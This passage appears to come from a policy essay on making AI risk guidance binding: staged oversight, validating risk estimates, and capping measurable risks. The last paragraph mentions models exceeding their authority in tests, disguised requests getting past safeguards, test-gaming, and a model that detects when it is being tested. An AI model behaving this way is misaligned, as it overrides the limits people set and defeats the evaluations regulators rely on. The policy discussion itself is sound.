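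Guidance could also become binding over time. Belfield proposes starting with a duty to notify the government of large training runs, then requiring risk assessments, and eventually requiring a regulator's approval. Companies would begin by sharing their own safety tests, and later regulators could use independent tests to decide whether to allow releases. Companies that refused to comply could lose access to advanced chips. Belfield would tighten the rules as AI becomes more capable and dangerous. That makes sense for oversight in general, but greater danger doesn't make risk estimates more accurate.

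A numeric limit should become binding for a different reason, which is that the risk estimates have passed a test. A law could require, for example, that two independent teams using a published method get results within a factor of three of each other, and that their earlier forecasts of attack rates roughly match what happened. The law would also need to set a review date, or the guidance might never become binding. The NRC still keeps numeric accident limits out of its reactor rules 27 years after its white paper. Bommasani and colleagues advise policymakers to plan to replace a metric as well as update its value, because tests of AI go out of date.

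A third design would set binding limits on the risks that people can measure and use estimates of total risk only as guidance. A regulator could cap how often a model exceeds its authority in tests, or how many disguised requests get past all its safeguards together. Developers would be tempted to train their models to pass those tests, so the regulator would have to keep the tasks secret and change them often. Even that might not be enough if a model can tell when someone is testing it.
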